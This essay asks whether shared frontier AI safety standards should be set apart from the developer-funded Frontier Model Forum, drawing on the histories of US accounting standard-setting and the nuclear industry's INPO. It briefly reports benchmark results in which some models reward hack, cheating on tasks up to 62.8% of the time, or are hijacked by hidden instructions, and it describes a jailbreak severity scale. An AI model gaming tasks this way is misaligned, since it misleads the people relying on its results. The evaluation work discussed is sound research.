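# Setting shared AI safety standards apart from industry coordination bodies

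## Standard-setting, industry coordination and the reasons to separate them

A safety standard is a written requirement or test method that several organisations share and that others can use to judge a company's products or practices. Drilling rigs, nuclear plants, company accounts and card payments all have such standards, but the most capable AI systems have very few. The companies that train these systems, the frontier developers, compete for the same customers, and each publishes its own safety policy. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), an Oxford analysis of five such policies, reports that they increasingly share an outline but differ in their terms and in how companies carry them out. Common rules would let governments and customers compare developers, and careful companies would have less to fear from careless rivals.

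The developers already meet to discuss safety at the Frontier Model Forum, an American non-profit, but they fund it and their employees sit on its board. The question is whether these rival companies should write their shared rules there or give the job to a body they do not control. It became pressing in September 2026, when, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, three of the Forum's members were planning a new body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

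### Five functions

People use "standard-setting" loosely for several jobs, and some of the disagreement about who should do it comes from running them together.

Writing a standard means agreeing on a text. *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), invites people to do this. ANSI accredits the organisations that develop standards in the United States. One of them, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), has begun a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI and is asking companies, officials, academics and civil society groups to take part.

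Testing is separate from setting standards, and different people can do it. In December 2026 the testing company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. Some measure how often a model cheats on a task, and others measure how easily an instruction hidden in a document can hijack the model. Gray Swan publishes the scores, but somebody else has to decide which score is good enough.

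Enforcement penalises failure, for example with a fine, an expulsion or a delayed release. Frontier developers mostly enforce their own rules. Under the policies that the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes, a developer sets capability thresholds, tests whether a model has reached one, and adds safeguards if it has. The three companies behind the new body want stronger enforcement. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), their model is the American regulator of brokers and investment firms. That regulator is a self-regulatory organisation, which is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry.

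Information-sharing involves no pass mark. A developer that finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, can warn rivals whose models may have the same weakness.

Companies lobby to influence the government's rules. In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a House of Representatives committee accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of free-riding on American models. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the complaint concerned distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one.

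### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023, in a post that Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to a Frontier Model Forum announcement that month. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), named the same six members to a House subcommittee in June 2026, in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*. They do not include xAI, Nvidia or any Chinese developer.

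The Frontier Model Forum falls under section 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. Organisations in this category may lobby, and many exist to do so, but the Forum's *Our mission* states that it "does not engage in lobbying". That makes it a coordination body, through which competing firms share information and agree on practices, rather than a typical trade association, which promotes its members' common interests and usually lobbies for them. This difference rests on the Forum's own policy, which the board could presumably change.

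Members' fees pay for all of the Frontier Model Forum's work. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, a small fraction of what its members spend on a single large model. The report also lists six board members, one from each company and none from outside. Four have titles in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. The founders promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds "over the coming months", and in September 2024 the Forum was still promising one, with members from academia and civil society. Two years later, its description of its own governance did not include an advisory board.

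The Forum has three mandates: to "identify best practices and support standards development" for frontier AI safety and security, to advance the science of the subject, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. Under the scientific mandate, it has supported, and since 2025 managed, the AI Safety Fund, which received $12 million from the four founding companies and several philanthropies. One grantee, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, built a test of 322 questions on practical laboratory virology that developers and regulators can use to gauge how much a model would help someone working with viruses. The rest of the Forum's output is mostly written documents. By the end of July 2026, its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) to thresholds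 for biological risk, along with five comments to American government bodies.

An outside body could not easily copy the Forum's information-sharing. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement, signed by all the members in March 2025, that is limited to member firms and to three kinds of information. Members may report vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data; threats, such as a group trying to break into a developer's systems; and "capabilities of concern", such as signs that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds a list of nine permitted uses. A company that learns of a jailbreak of a rival's model may use the knowledge to repair its own safeguards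 or improve its own tests, but not to build a better product in general. Lawyers designed the arrangement to protect intellectual property and to keep the members within antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may tell each other.

By the Forum's own account, the scheme has worked. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that the Forum planned to pilot sharing with frontier companies outside its membership. Outsiders have little to check this against. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, who was glad such bodies exist, pointed out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how members enforce it.

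The Frontier Model Forum claims only to support the development of standards, and it has mostly done so by helping with other people's projects. It commented on a draft testing standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Forum asked the agency to say more about the difficulty of specifying risks for general-purpose models. Meserole has publicly backed the INCITS project.

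The Frontier Model Forum has recently gone further. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists "standardized evaluation protocols and reporting requirements" among its aims, which sounds much like writing standards. In November 2026, its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presented a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks that could help hackers. An assessor scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it adds, how wide a range of attacks it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* says the Forum aims for a standard that works across companies but advises against relying on version 1.0 yet. The scale imposes no requirements, but an official or a customer could use it to judge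 how well a developer's safeguards hold, which would make it in effect a shared test method.

The Frontier Model Forum cannot make Google adopt a threshold that Anthropic uses, or order a member to delay a model, and it has even less influence over companies that never joined. Its strongest means of influence is control over admission. Its *Membership* criteria require an applicant to acknowledge publicly that frontier models carry risks, to disclose how it evaluates them, and to show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. These are sensible conditions for admission, but the criteria mention no penalty for a member that later lets its reviews weaken.

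### Why separate them

Separation means that the trade association or coordination body does not control the standard-setter's purpose, board, money, staff or enforcement. The oldest argument for separation is that a lobbyist's duty is to its members, who generally want rules that are cheap to follow. A demanding standard is dangerous to those members because a legislature may later make it compulsory. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, a presidential commission found that this conflict of interest had compromised the oil industry's main lobby as a standard-setter.

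The argument applies partly to a body that does not lobby. The Forum sends no lobbyists to Congress, but most of its directors hold policy or public affairs posts at companies that do make their case there. Distillation shows how little can separate the Forum's safety work from its members' lobbying. It is a safety problem because a copied model can have the skills of the original without the safeguards. It is also a commercial problem, which American officials estimate costs Silicon Valley developers billions of dollars in annual profit, according to a source cited in a report carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exchange information on distillation through the Forum, while OpenAI presses the matter with lawmakers separately. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policies, but he also warned that efforts to secure critical infrastructure would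 fail unless they dealt with distillation, and he advised policymakers to build on existing information channels instead of creating new ones. This may well be good advice, but it is also what the six members would want Congress to hear. A standards body that shared a director and a board with the Forum would have trouble showing that its thresholds did not also reflect what the members wanted.

The next worry is that a voluntary body, which needs its members to stay, tends to adopt the rule that its least willing member will accept. Gray Swan's scores, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, suggest how weak that rule could be. On reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Both companies belong to the Forum. The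 comparison is a little unfair, since Flash is Google's line of cheaper and faster models, but a limit on cheating that every member's products could meet today would restrict very little. The order changes on hidden instructions, where two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best. Each company would therefore have a different clause it wanted to weaken, and if members trade favours, several clauses could end up weak.

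This tendency has exceptions. Companies with good scores gain from a strict rule that embarrasses their rivals, and they may push for one. But a standard that a few leading companies write to suit themselves can shut out smaller competitors. Either way, the drafting follows the interests of those who take part. This is usually called capture, which means that a standards body comes to serve the firms it sets standards for instead of its stated purpose.

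Credibility may matter most, even to the companies. They want a standard partly so that regulators, insurers and customers will believe them when they say they meet it. If the Forum wrote the standard, however good, outsiders who cannot follow the technical detail would look at who wrote it and see six companies judging their own work. The rating scale for jailbreaks already has a mild version of this problem. The public may comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum will then review the comments "in consultation with our members", though the scale will rate jailbreaks of those members' models.

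### Why keep them together

The companies know things that nobody else does, because they see their models before release, hold the records of attempted misuse, and have tried safeguards that failed. Anthropic's head of public affairs credited the jailbreak scale to security experts across the member companies. An independent body would have to hire such people away from the companies, borrow them, or work without their expertise.

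Speed also matters, because a test that arrives two model generations late does not protect anyone. Standards bodies write international standards by consensus and revise them only every few years. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* describes the existing ones as often abstract, written without frontier AI in mind, and too slow to keep up with it. The companies move faster when they want to. Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks in July 2026, and the Forum had published a version for its whole membership by November. In June of that year, INCITS was still recruiting contributors to its framework, which is open to everyone.

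Creating duplicate bodies also has drawbacks. Few people can design a serious test for biological or cyber risk, and the same ones take part in the Forum, INCITS and government consultations. Meserole argued to Congress that building on trusted relationships is faster than setting up institutions from scratch. His remark is probably true, though I would discount it a little because he was talking about information channels and he runs one.

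Finally, separation may make companies less candid. The Frontier Model Forum argues in its brief on information-sharing that sharing loses its value quickly once participants fear a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. A company will say much more about a near miss to rivals who have promised to use the knowledge only for safety than to an organisation that can fine it.

The candour argument is a good one, but it supports separating confidential reporting from enforcement, not from standard-setting. If fear of punishment silences people, the body that receives their reports should not also punish them, and a Forum that took on enforcement would damage what it does best. If standard-setting moved to a separate body, the companies could lose the benefit of having those reports inform the standards. The Forum has used its members' confidential reports to write guidance on handling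 dangerous prompts. A separate standards body would not see those reports unless the members agreed to share them, and it might spend a year writing a test for jailbreaks that were already out of date.

Objections to separation based on expertise and speed are weaker than they seem, because they concern who drafts a standard, and the case for separation is mostly about who approves it. Company engineers can write the first draft of a test under a board that does not answer to their employers. It is less clear whether the board would understand the draft well enough to reject it.

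### Five points where separation is made or missed

Separation is a matter of degree, since an organisation can have its own name and office and still depend on the industry for everything important. Industries that faced this choice before AI did have chosen different degrees of separation, and five points account for most of the difference between them.

The stated purpose is the easiest of the five points to get right because it only has to be written down, so a good one proves little if the body does badly on the other four. A charter can give a body a single job, or it can add promoting the industry. The Forum's mission does not include promoting the industry, but it combines best practices with confidential sharing, so the same small organisation must both criticise its members and keep their confidences.

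Whoever holds the board seats can block decisions, so it matters how many directors work for the companies, who appoints the others, and whether the companies can remove them. A majority of independent directors is less independent than it appears if the industry picks them and can dismiss them. The companies hold every seat on the Forum's board. The advisory board that its founders promised would have brought in outside views, but advisers do not vote on the board's decisions.

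Whether a funder can stop paying matters more than who the funder is. If the six members contribute equally, one departure would cost the Forum a sixth of its income. Members commit to at least three years of support, which reduces the threat. A compulsory levy would remove it, but a levy normally requires a law. Gray Swan has tried a partial remedy. It does private evaluations for AI developers, but it pays for its public ones itself, keeps editorial control over them and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It also developed 12 of its benchmarks with Nvidia, and it is mildly reassuring that Nvidia's open model then came out worst on hidden instructions, compromised in 94.3% of cases. But the firm still earns money from companies it ranks, and readers have to trust it to follow its policy when a large client complains.

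The independence of technical staff is easy to overlook. If everyone who understands the tests is on loan from a developer, even a formally independent board cannot tell a real engineering limit from a convenient one. Independent staff are expensive to hire because AI salaries are high, and the Forum's entire budget of $3 million would not hire many researchers away from its own members. A standards body needs a larger income to hire people who can contradict Google about a Google model. The developers are the obvious source of that income, so the body may end up depending on them for money instead.

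The last point is the power to sanction, without which a body can publish a good standard that companies ignore. A weak sanction, such as expulsion from a voluntary association, deters only members who value membership, and an expelled developer could keep selling its models. Stronger penalties are dangerous when competitors control them, because competitors can use them against each other. For both reasons, private standards bodies that punish effectively tend to be backed by a government authority that can approve, override or replace what they do.

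## Accounting: moving the rules out of the profession's association

Until 1973, the rules for company accounts in the United States were written by the accountants' own professional association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Many of its members worked for audit firms, which check companies' accounts for investors but are paid by the companies. A firm that helped write a rule its clients opposed therefore risked losing them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the stock market, had the legal power to write the rules itself but mostly left this to the accountants.

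### The Accounting Principles Board

The association set up its first rule-writing committee in 1939. Over 20 years the committee issued 51 bulletins and got rid of some questionable practices. But it avoided choosing between methods already in wide use, and investors had trouble comparing companies' profits. In 1959 the AICPA replaced it with the Accounting Principles Board.

That board had 18 members when the AICPA's *Establishing Financial Accounting Standards* appeared in 1972. All of them had to belong to the AICPA, 14 practised as public accountants, and by tradition each of the eight largest audit firms held a seat. Members kept their jobs and received no pay for the board's work, which they did on their employers' time. Their firms bore about $2.1 million of the $2.8 million annual cost. Employees of the largest firms therefore helped write the rules that those firms applied.

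The 1972 report came from a group of seven that the AICPA had appointed after several years of public criticism of company accounts. The group's chairman, Francis Wheat, was a lawyer and former SEC commissioner, and four of its seven members came from outside public accounting.

Wheat's group did not accuse anyone of voting as a client wished. It found the risk of client pressure hard to measure, and it noted the argument that a large firm's many clients might want different things, so that their pressure would cancel out. Pressure from a member's own partners worried the group more. Its main objection was that the board's position was weaker if people believed it gave in to clients, even if they were wrong. The group saw no way to fix this while members kept their other jobs.

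Defenders of the old board replied that people still in practice know which rules will work. The group thought they were undermining their own case, because the more a member's continuing ties to a firm matter, the harder it is to claim the member has undivided loyalty. An AI standards body that borrowed its experts from developers would have the same problem.

Part-time work was also slow. Only 11 of the 24 research studies that the AICPA authorised between 1959 and 1967 had appeared by the end of 1971.

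### A separate board and a separate foundation

The group proposed a Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) with seven full-time, salaried members. They would give up every other business affiliation and serve five-year terms, renewable once. The trustees could remove them early only for causes such as disability or misconduct. Three members would not need to be certified accountants, so company finance executives could join. One member of the old board compared this to letting a baseball batter call the balls and strikes. The group answered that a batter may reasonably help write the rules, and that an executive who joined would have left the company anyway.

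A new Financial Accounting Foundation, separate from every professional body, would appoint the board and raise its money. The AICPA would still have strong influence over the foundation. The AICPA's president would be one of the nine trustees, and its directors would appoint the other eight, choosing four of them from names put forward by other organisations. The group wanted the AICPA involved because it could discipline its own members, while FASB had no power to punish anyone. The group also feared that accountants would not support rules in which their association had no part.

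The group also considered giving the whole job to a government agency but decided against it, partly because it expected an agency to be more open to political pressure than a private board.

FASB replaced the old board in 1973, largely on the group's plan. That December the SEC announced that it would look to FASB for accounting standards, as the SEC Historical Society's *Financial Accounting Standards Board (1973 – present)* recounts. This recognition, which the SEC could withdraw, gave FASB's rules force over listed companies without giving FASB any power to punish. The SEC had intervened actively in the work of the AICPA's part-time committees but did so less after 1973, according to Zeff's *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process for Financial Reporting* (2021). The magazine *CFO* counted only one formal override of FASB in the next 30 years, over the costs of oil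 and gas exploration.

FASB's members had cut their outside ties, but companies could still try to influence the board through the foundation, whose trustees appointed its members. In 1996 the Financial Executives Institute, an association of corporate finance managers, made proposals that the SEC saw as an attempt to bring the foundation, and through it FASB, under the control of the companies that prepare accounts. The trustees seemed receptive. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, threatened to withdraw recognition unless most trustees represented the public interest, and in July the foundation gave way and limited the companies to a quarter of the seats. The companies might well have succeeded if no agency had been able to make a credible threat.

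Separation changed who served on the board less than one might expect. By the SEC Historical Society's count, 18 of the 43 people who had served on FASB by mid-2012, and all but one of its chairmen, came directly from public accounting firms. This is partly because those firms have the expertise. But Wheat's group also expected members to return to practice or industry with better reputations, which gives them some reason to please future employers.

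### Voluntary money and the mandatory fee

FASB was at first funded by publication sales and donations. Accountants gave most of the donations, companies gave substantial amounts, and the investors who relied on the accounts gave almost nothing. Sources differ on how much of the budget the donations covered. CFO put them at about a third of the annual budget just before the funding system changed, with the money coming from audit firms, the AICPA and some 1,000 corporations. The Accounting Today column *FASB Finally Finds Freedom at 40* describes an earlier period when corporate contributions supplied most of the money. Even a third is enough to make a board worry about decisions its donors would dislike.

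Wheat's group had considered a charge on companies listed on the stock exchanges but thought it had little chance of adoption. Congress adopted one only after a series of accounting scandals, including the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced the gifts with a compulsory annual fee on listed companies.

To qualify under the act, a standards body needed a board of trustees that served the public interest and a majority of trustees who had not worked with an audit firm for at least two years. The SEC (2003) found that FASB and its foundation met the act's conditions. Each year the foundation draws up a budget, the SEC reviews it, and companies pay fees based on their market value. Total fees may not exceed the costs that the budget allows FASB to recover. The act's stated aim, as the SEC quotes it, is "an independent, stable source of funding".

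The fee mattered because companies and audit firms can no longer punish FASB by withholding contributions, and the trustees no longer have to ask for donations from the businesses their board regulates.

Dennis Beresford, who chaired FASB in the 1990s, told CFO that the fee made the board more independent of business but perhaps less independent of Washington, because the SEC could make difficulties over the budget. His experience in 1994 had given him reason to be wary of Washington.

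### The stock-option dispute

A stock option is a right to buy a company's shares later at a price fixed today. Suppose a company gives an executive options on 100,000 shares at $20 each, when the shares also trade at $20. Under a rule that the Accounting Principles Board issued in 1972, the cost of an option was generally the market price minus the purchase price, which here is zero. But the option still has value, because the shares may rise and the executive doesn't have to buy if they fall. If each option is worth $7, the executive has received $700,000 of pay that never reduces the company's reported profit.

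In June 1993 FASB proposed that companies estimate the fair value of stock options at the grant date and count it as an expense. Opponents argued that no cash left the company, that the calculation of earnings per share already reflected the extra shares, and that nobody could measure the value reliably. The last objection had some force, but recording no expense amounted to valuing the options at zero, which was usually a bad estimate. The old rule also made a company that paid in options look more profitable than an identical company that paid in cash.

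Technology companies depended on options and fought the plan hard. An article carried by vLex describes letter-writing campaigns by a coalition that included IBM, Apple, McDonald's and the National Venture Capital Association. A memo for a March 1994 rally in Silicon Valley, reproduced in the SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options*, blamed "7 FASB Bureaucrats". The six largest accounting firms sent a joint letter expressing concern about the plan while accountants were still FASB's main donors.

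The greatest danger came from Congress. Senator Joseph Lieberman had called FASB's process a sham (Office of Senator Joe Lieberman, *Senator Lieberman Calls For SEC Action On Stock Options*, 1993). He introduced a bill that would have cancelled the effect of the proposal and made the SEC redo the whole process of setting standards. Beresford thought the bill would in effect put the board out of business. On 3 May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 to urge FASB to leave the treatment of options alone (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 98*). The same day it voted 94 to 2 for a statement on protecting accounting principles (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 97*), so at least 82 senators must have supported both. Beresford (1994) wrote to Senator Carl Levin that the 94 to 2 vote had heartened the board, but neither vote was binding and Lieberman's bill remained a threat.

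Levitt had supported FASB, but he advised it not to risk its future. The board retreated in 1994, and the standard it issued in October 1995 required companies only to disclose the cost of options in the notes to their accounts. Two members dissented. Levitt later told CFO that urging the retreat was "the biggest mistake I made" in eight years at the SEC. The magazine also reported a common view that leaving options uncounted had encouraged executives to inflate share prices and helped to cause the later frauds. That is plausible but hard to prove, because share prices had many other reasons to rise in the late 1990s.

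FASB tried again in 2003, and all seven members voted for expensing options. In July 2004 the House voted 312 to 111 for a bill that would have limited the requirement to options held by a company's top five executives, pending a study of the economic effects. Treasury & Risk's *Can Congress Derail Options Expensing* (2004) reported that the Senate was unlikely to take up the bill because Richard Shelby, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, opposed it. Four senators from both parties introduced a resolution supporting FASB, according to Accounting Today's *Accounting Rulemakers Get Support from Senate* (2004). FASB issued the rule that December.

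FASB's allies probably contributed more to its eventual victory than the new fee, which was introduced after its 1994 defeat. The fee meant that accounting firms and companies could no longer cut off FASB's money, but FASB had lost in 1994 because Congress threatened to pass a law, and a secure income does not prevent that. After Enron, few politicians wanted to defend flattering accounts, nearly 300 companies had already chosen to count options as an expense, the accounting firm Ernst & Young had dropped its opposition, and the SEC held firm. Even with this support, much depended on one committee chairman.

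FASB had been independent of the accountants' association for two decades before the 1994 defeat, and its members had no employers to please. The companies that would have had to follow the rule went instead to politicians who could abolish the board. Wheat's group had hoped that a private board would be safer from politics than an agency, but a private board that relies on an agency's recognition is exposed whenever the agency gives in to political pressure. AI developers could also turn to politicians if an independent body proposed a test that threatened a profitable model.

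### Audit standards and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

The 1973 reform covered only the rules for preparing accounts. Wheat's group left the rules for auditing them with an AICPA committee, reasoning that some FASB members would have no auditing experience and should not judge auditors' duties. The AICPA therefore kept writing the standards for its own members' audit work for almost three more decades.

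The Sarbanes-Oxley Act ended that for listed companies. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines firms that fall short. This makes it much more powerful than FASB, which only writes rules. It is also closer to the government, since the SEC appoints its five board members and approves its budget. The budget comes mainly from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers.

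The PCAOB's record is mixed, and some of the evidence is hard to interpret. Its latest inspection reports on the six largest audit firms showed better results, according to *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026), but the reports don't show whether this reflects better audits or more lenient inspectors. In 2025 the PCAOB interviewed more than 250 chairs of audit committees, the groups of company directors who oversee the auditor. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that they used inspection findings to compare audit firms.

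The PCAOB can also bar a firm from auditing listed companies, which the AICPA could not do by expelling a member. In November 2026, the PCAOB moved to revoke the registration of 97 firms, the largest mass revocation in its history, according to *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026). At the end of September, it had defeated a challenge by two anonymous auditors to its disciplinary proceedings (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*).

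The board's dependence on the SEC has become much more visible since 2025. An acting chairman led the board through the second half of that year, and it brought fewer enforcement actions than in 2024. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) cut the board's budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million and its fee by 18.4%, and reduced the chairman's pay by 52% and other members' by 42%. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said that the fee acted as a tax and that oversight of the budget guarded against excessive burdens on business. Eight days later the SEC (2026) appointed a new chairman and three other new members, keeping one member of the old board. Beresford had worried about this kind of pressure on FASB. Making a fee compulsory stops companies from cutting a regulator's income, but the body that approves the fee can still reduce it.

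The new chairman, Jim Logothetis, spent 40 years at Ernst & Young before retiring in 2019. That career gives him knowledge an outsider would lack, and it does not show that he favours his old firm. But the board's early decisions have eased some demands on auditors. In June 2026 it proposed to rescind parts of its 2024 standards on how audit firms check their own quality (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). One of those parts would have required the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls.

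## Nuclear power: a safety institute beside the trade association

American accountants lost the job of writing accounting rules to an outside board, but the companies that run America's nuclear plants kept control of their own safety standards. They gave the work to an institute that does not lobby.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of its core melted. A utility executive later told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, that within weeks of the accident utility executives had decided they needed a way to help one another focus on safety. On 28 June four industry associations announced plans for a national institute, as Mattson (1979) told the NRC's commissioners in *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives*.

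The president appointed the Kemeny Commission to investigate the accident. The utilities incorporated the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the commission had released its final report, according to Reliabilityweb's *learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power*. People often describe INPO as the industry's answer to the commission, and INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) credits the commission with helping to influence the decision to create the institute. But the utilities were probably acting at least as much from fear of what the government might do as on the commission's advice.

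### Separate from the lobbyists but run by the utilities

INPO does not lobby or campaign for nuclear power. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, does that today. American tax law treats INPO as a charity that relieves the government of a burden. INPO could lose that status if it promoted the industry, so its promise not to lobby is harder to drop than the Frontier Model Forum's.

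In most other respects, INPO belongs to the companies it judges. Its board consists of its own chief executive and chief executives of member utilities, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which includes a section by INPO. The 22 members pay most of its budget of about $110 million, and the board sets their dues each year. About a third of the technical staff are on loan, usually from utilities for 18 to 24 months. A council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry reviews INPO's work but can only advise.

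The founders at first wanted directors from outside the industry. They dropped the idea because the utilities might not have accepted such a board as legitimate (Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). Wheat's group had made the opposite choice for accounting seven years earlier.

INPO can afford staff who know enough to contradict a utility about its own reactor. Its budget is more than 30 times the Forum's and pays for about 305 permanent employees.

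### How INPO judges a plant

INPO starts from a written standard, its performance objectives and criteria, which describes good practice in 15 areas, including operations, maintenance and radiation protection. Utility staff help write the standard, and INPO issues the final text. It often goes beyond what the law requires. An NRC inspector checks whether a plant complies with specific federal rules, while an INPO team looks at how well people run the plant as a whole.

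A team visits each plant about every two years. A full review team has 18 to 25 members, including staff from other utilities. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies and, where possible, follows a refuelling or a start-up. Smaller teams make the visits between full reviews. Utilities also send INPO operating data every month. A station with three reactors can compare them with one another and with the rest of the industry, as an INPO executive explains in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). When a team finds a serious gap, it records an "area for improvement". The utility has to respond, and INPO checks later whether the response worked.

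The plant also gets a grade, from 1 for excellent to 5 for a plant whose safety margin has shrunk substantially. The grading grew out of a 1983 meeting of chief executives. INPO reported in 2007 that no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade. The team gives its results to the utility's chief executive in private at the end of the visit.

The chief executives also see one another's grades at an annual meeting. One of them described a session to the political scientist Joseph Rees, whose book on INPO appeared in 1994. INPO's president put the utilities' names on a screen, starting with those graded 1, which received a plaque, and ending with those graded 4 or 5, whose problems the group then discussed. The executive called this "management by embarrassment". Taylor and Wolak judge that it worked very well on the owners of poor plants.

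INPO handles training through a separate system, which is the most independent part of its work. INPO staff and utility employees inspect each plant's training programmes, but the National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit them. In 2007 each panel had five members, at most two of them from utilities, and the NRC nominated some of the candidates. The board can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC accepts that the board's standards meet federal training requirements, which gives this private board's decisions some public authority.

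INPO also has financial leverage. It sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the utilities own collectively, and the results affect what each utility pays for cover. If a utility ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive goes to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. It had never done so as of 2007, but it warned that a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance. Federal rules require plants to carry insurance, so this private sanction depends partly on government regulation.

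### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of how much pressure INPO could put on a stubborn member. In December 1984 an INPO evaluation found "clear evidence of declining performance", according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, by the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert. The next year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls, but the agency charged no violation.

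Taylor and Wolak, who rely on Rees's book, describe a long stalemate. INPO's evaluators found that managers were unwilling to enforce standards and head office gave little support to changes. A year later, they again found serious problems. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the company's chief executive and met its senior managers privately, but another evaluation found many problems.

In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then formed an industry panel that harshly criticised the company's senior management. The company's board pushed the top managers into early retirement, and their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

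This is weaker evidence that INPO can discipline a member than its admirers claim. INPO noticed the decline more than two years before the NRC acted, but its private warnings had achieved little by then, and the managers left only after the government had closed their plant. INPO's panel probably decided who took the blame, while the shutdown put pressure on the board to act.

The system failed more plainly at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that boric acid, which had been leaking for years, had eaten a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the hot, pressurised water. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design/ Safety by Intent #53* lists similar earlier leaks at three American plants and one in France. Davis-Besse's owner knew about those leaks but had no obligation to act.

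INPO existed largely to make sure plants learned from each other's problems, so this was a failure at its central task. The NRC did no better. The Union of Concerned Scientists took the recommendations of the agency's own review to imply that its rules were adequate but badly enforced.

INPO took sensible steps, but only after the near miss, which it called a defining moment for the industry. In 2002 it told every plant to have its managers discuss the case, to examine periodically how seriously staff took safety, and to track down any abnormal reading that nobody could readily explain. In 2003 it began special visits to look for corrosion and leaks.

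### Hostages of each other

The utilities accepted these intrusions because they believed an accident at one plant could ruin all of them. Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other* from this idea. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, had told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". A careful utility in California could lose its licence because of a badly run plant in Ohio, so it had a reason to send its engineers there.

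Germany's response to the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan supports the argument. Germany gave up nuclear power altogether, although its own plants had not caused the accident. Taylor and Wolak add that the argument depends on a believable threat to close the whole industry, and that this threat is believable because a country can make electricity in other ways. They contrast this with banking, where governments think they cannot do without the large firms, so the industry has less to fear from one firm's recklessness.

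Shared danger gives utilities a reason to watch one another, but Peach Bottom showed that a careless utility can still ignore the others. The utilities also needed grades, insurance and a regulator to make such a utility respond.

AI developers may not be hostages to the same degree as nuclear operators. A disaster involving one company's model might bring strict rules for every company, or it might just send that company's customers to a rival. And as more businesses and governments come to depend on AI, a threat to switch all of it off becomes less believable, which would make AI more like banking than nuclear power.

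### Did INPO make plants safer?

American plants became safer and more reliable. By INPO's count, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, most plants had no such shutdowns, and workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level. No American plant has had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979.

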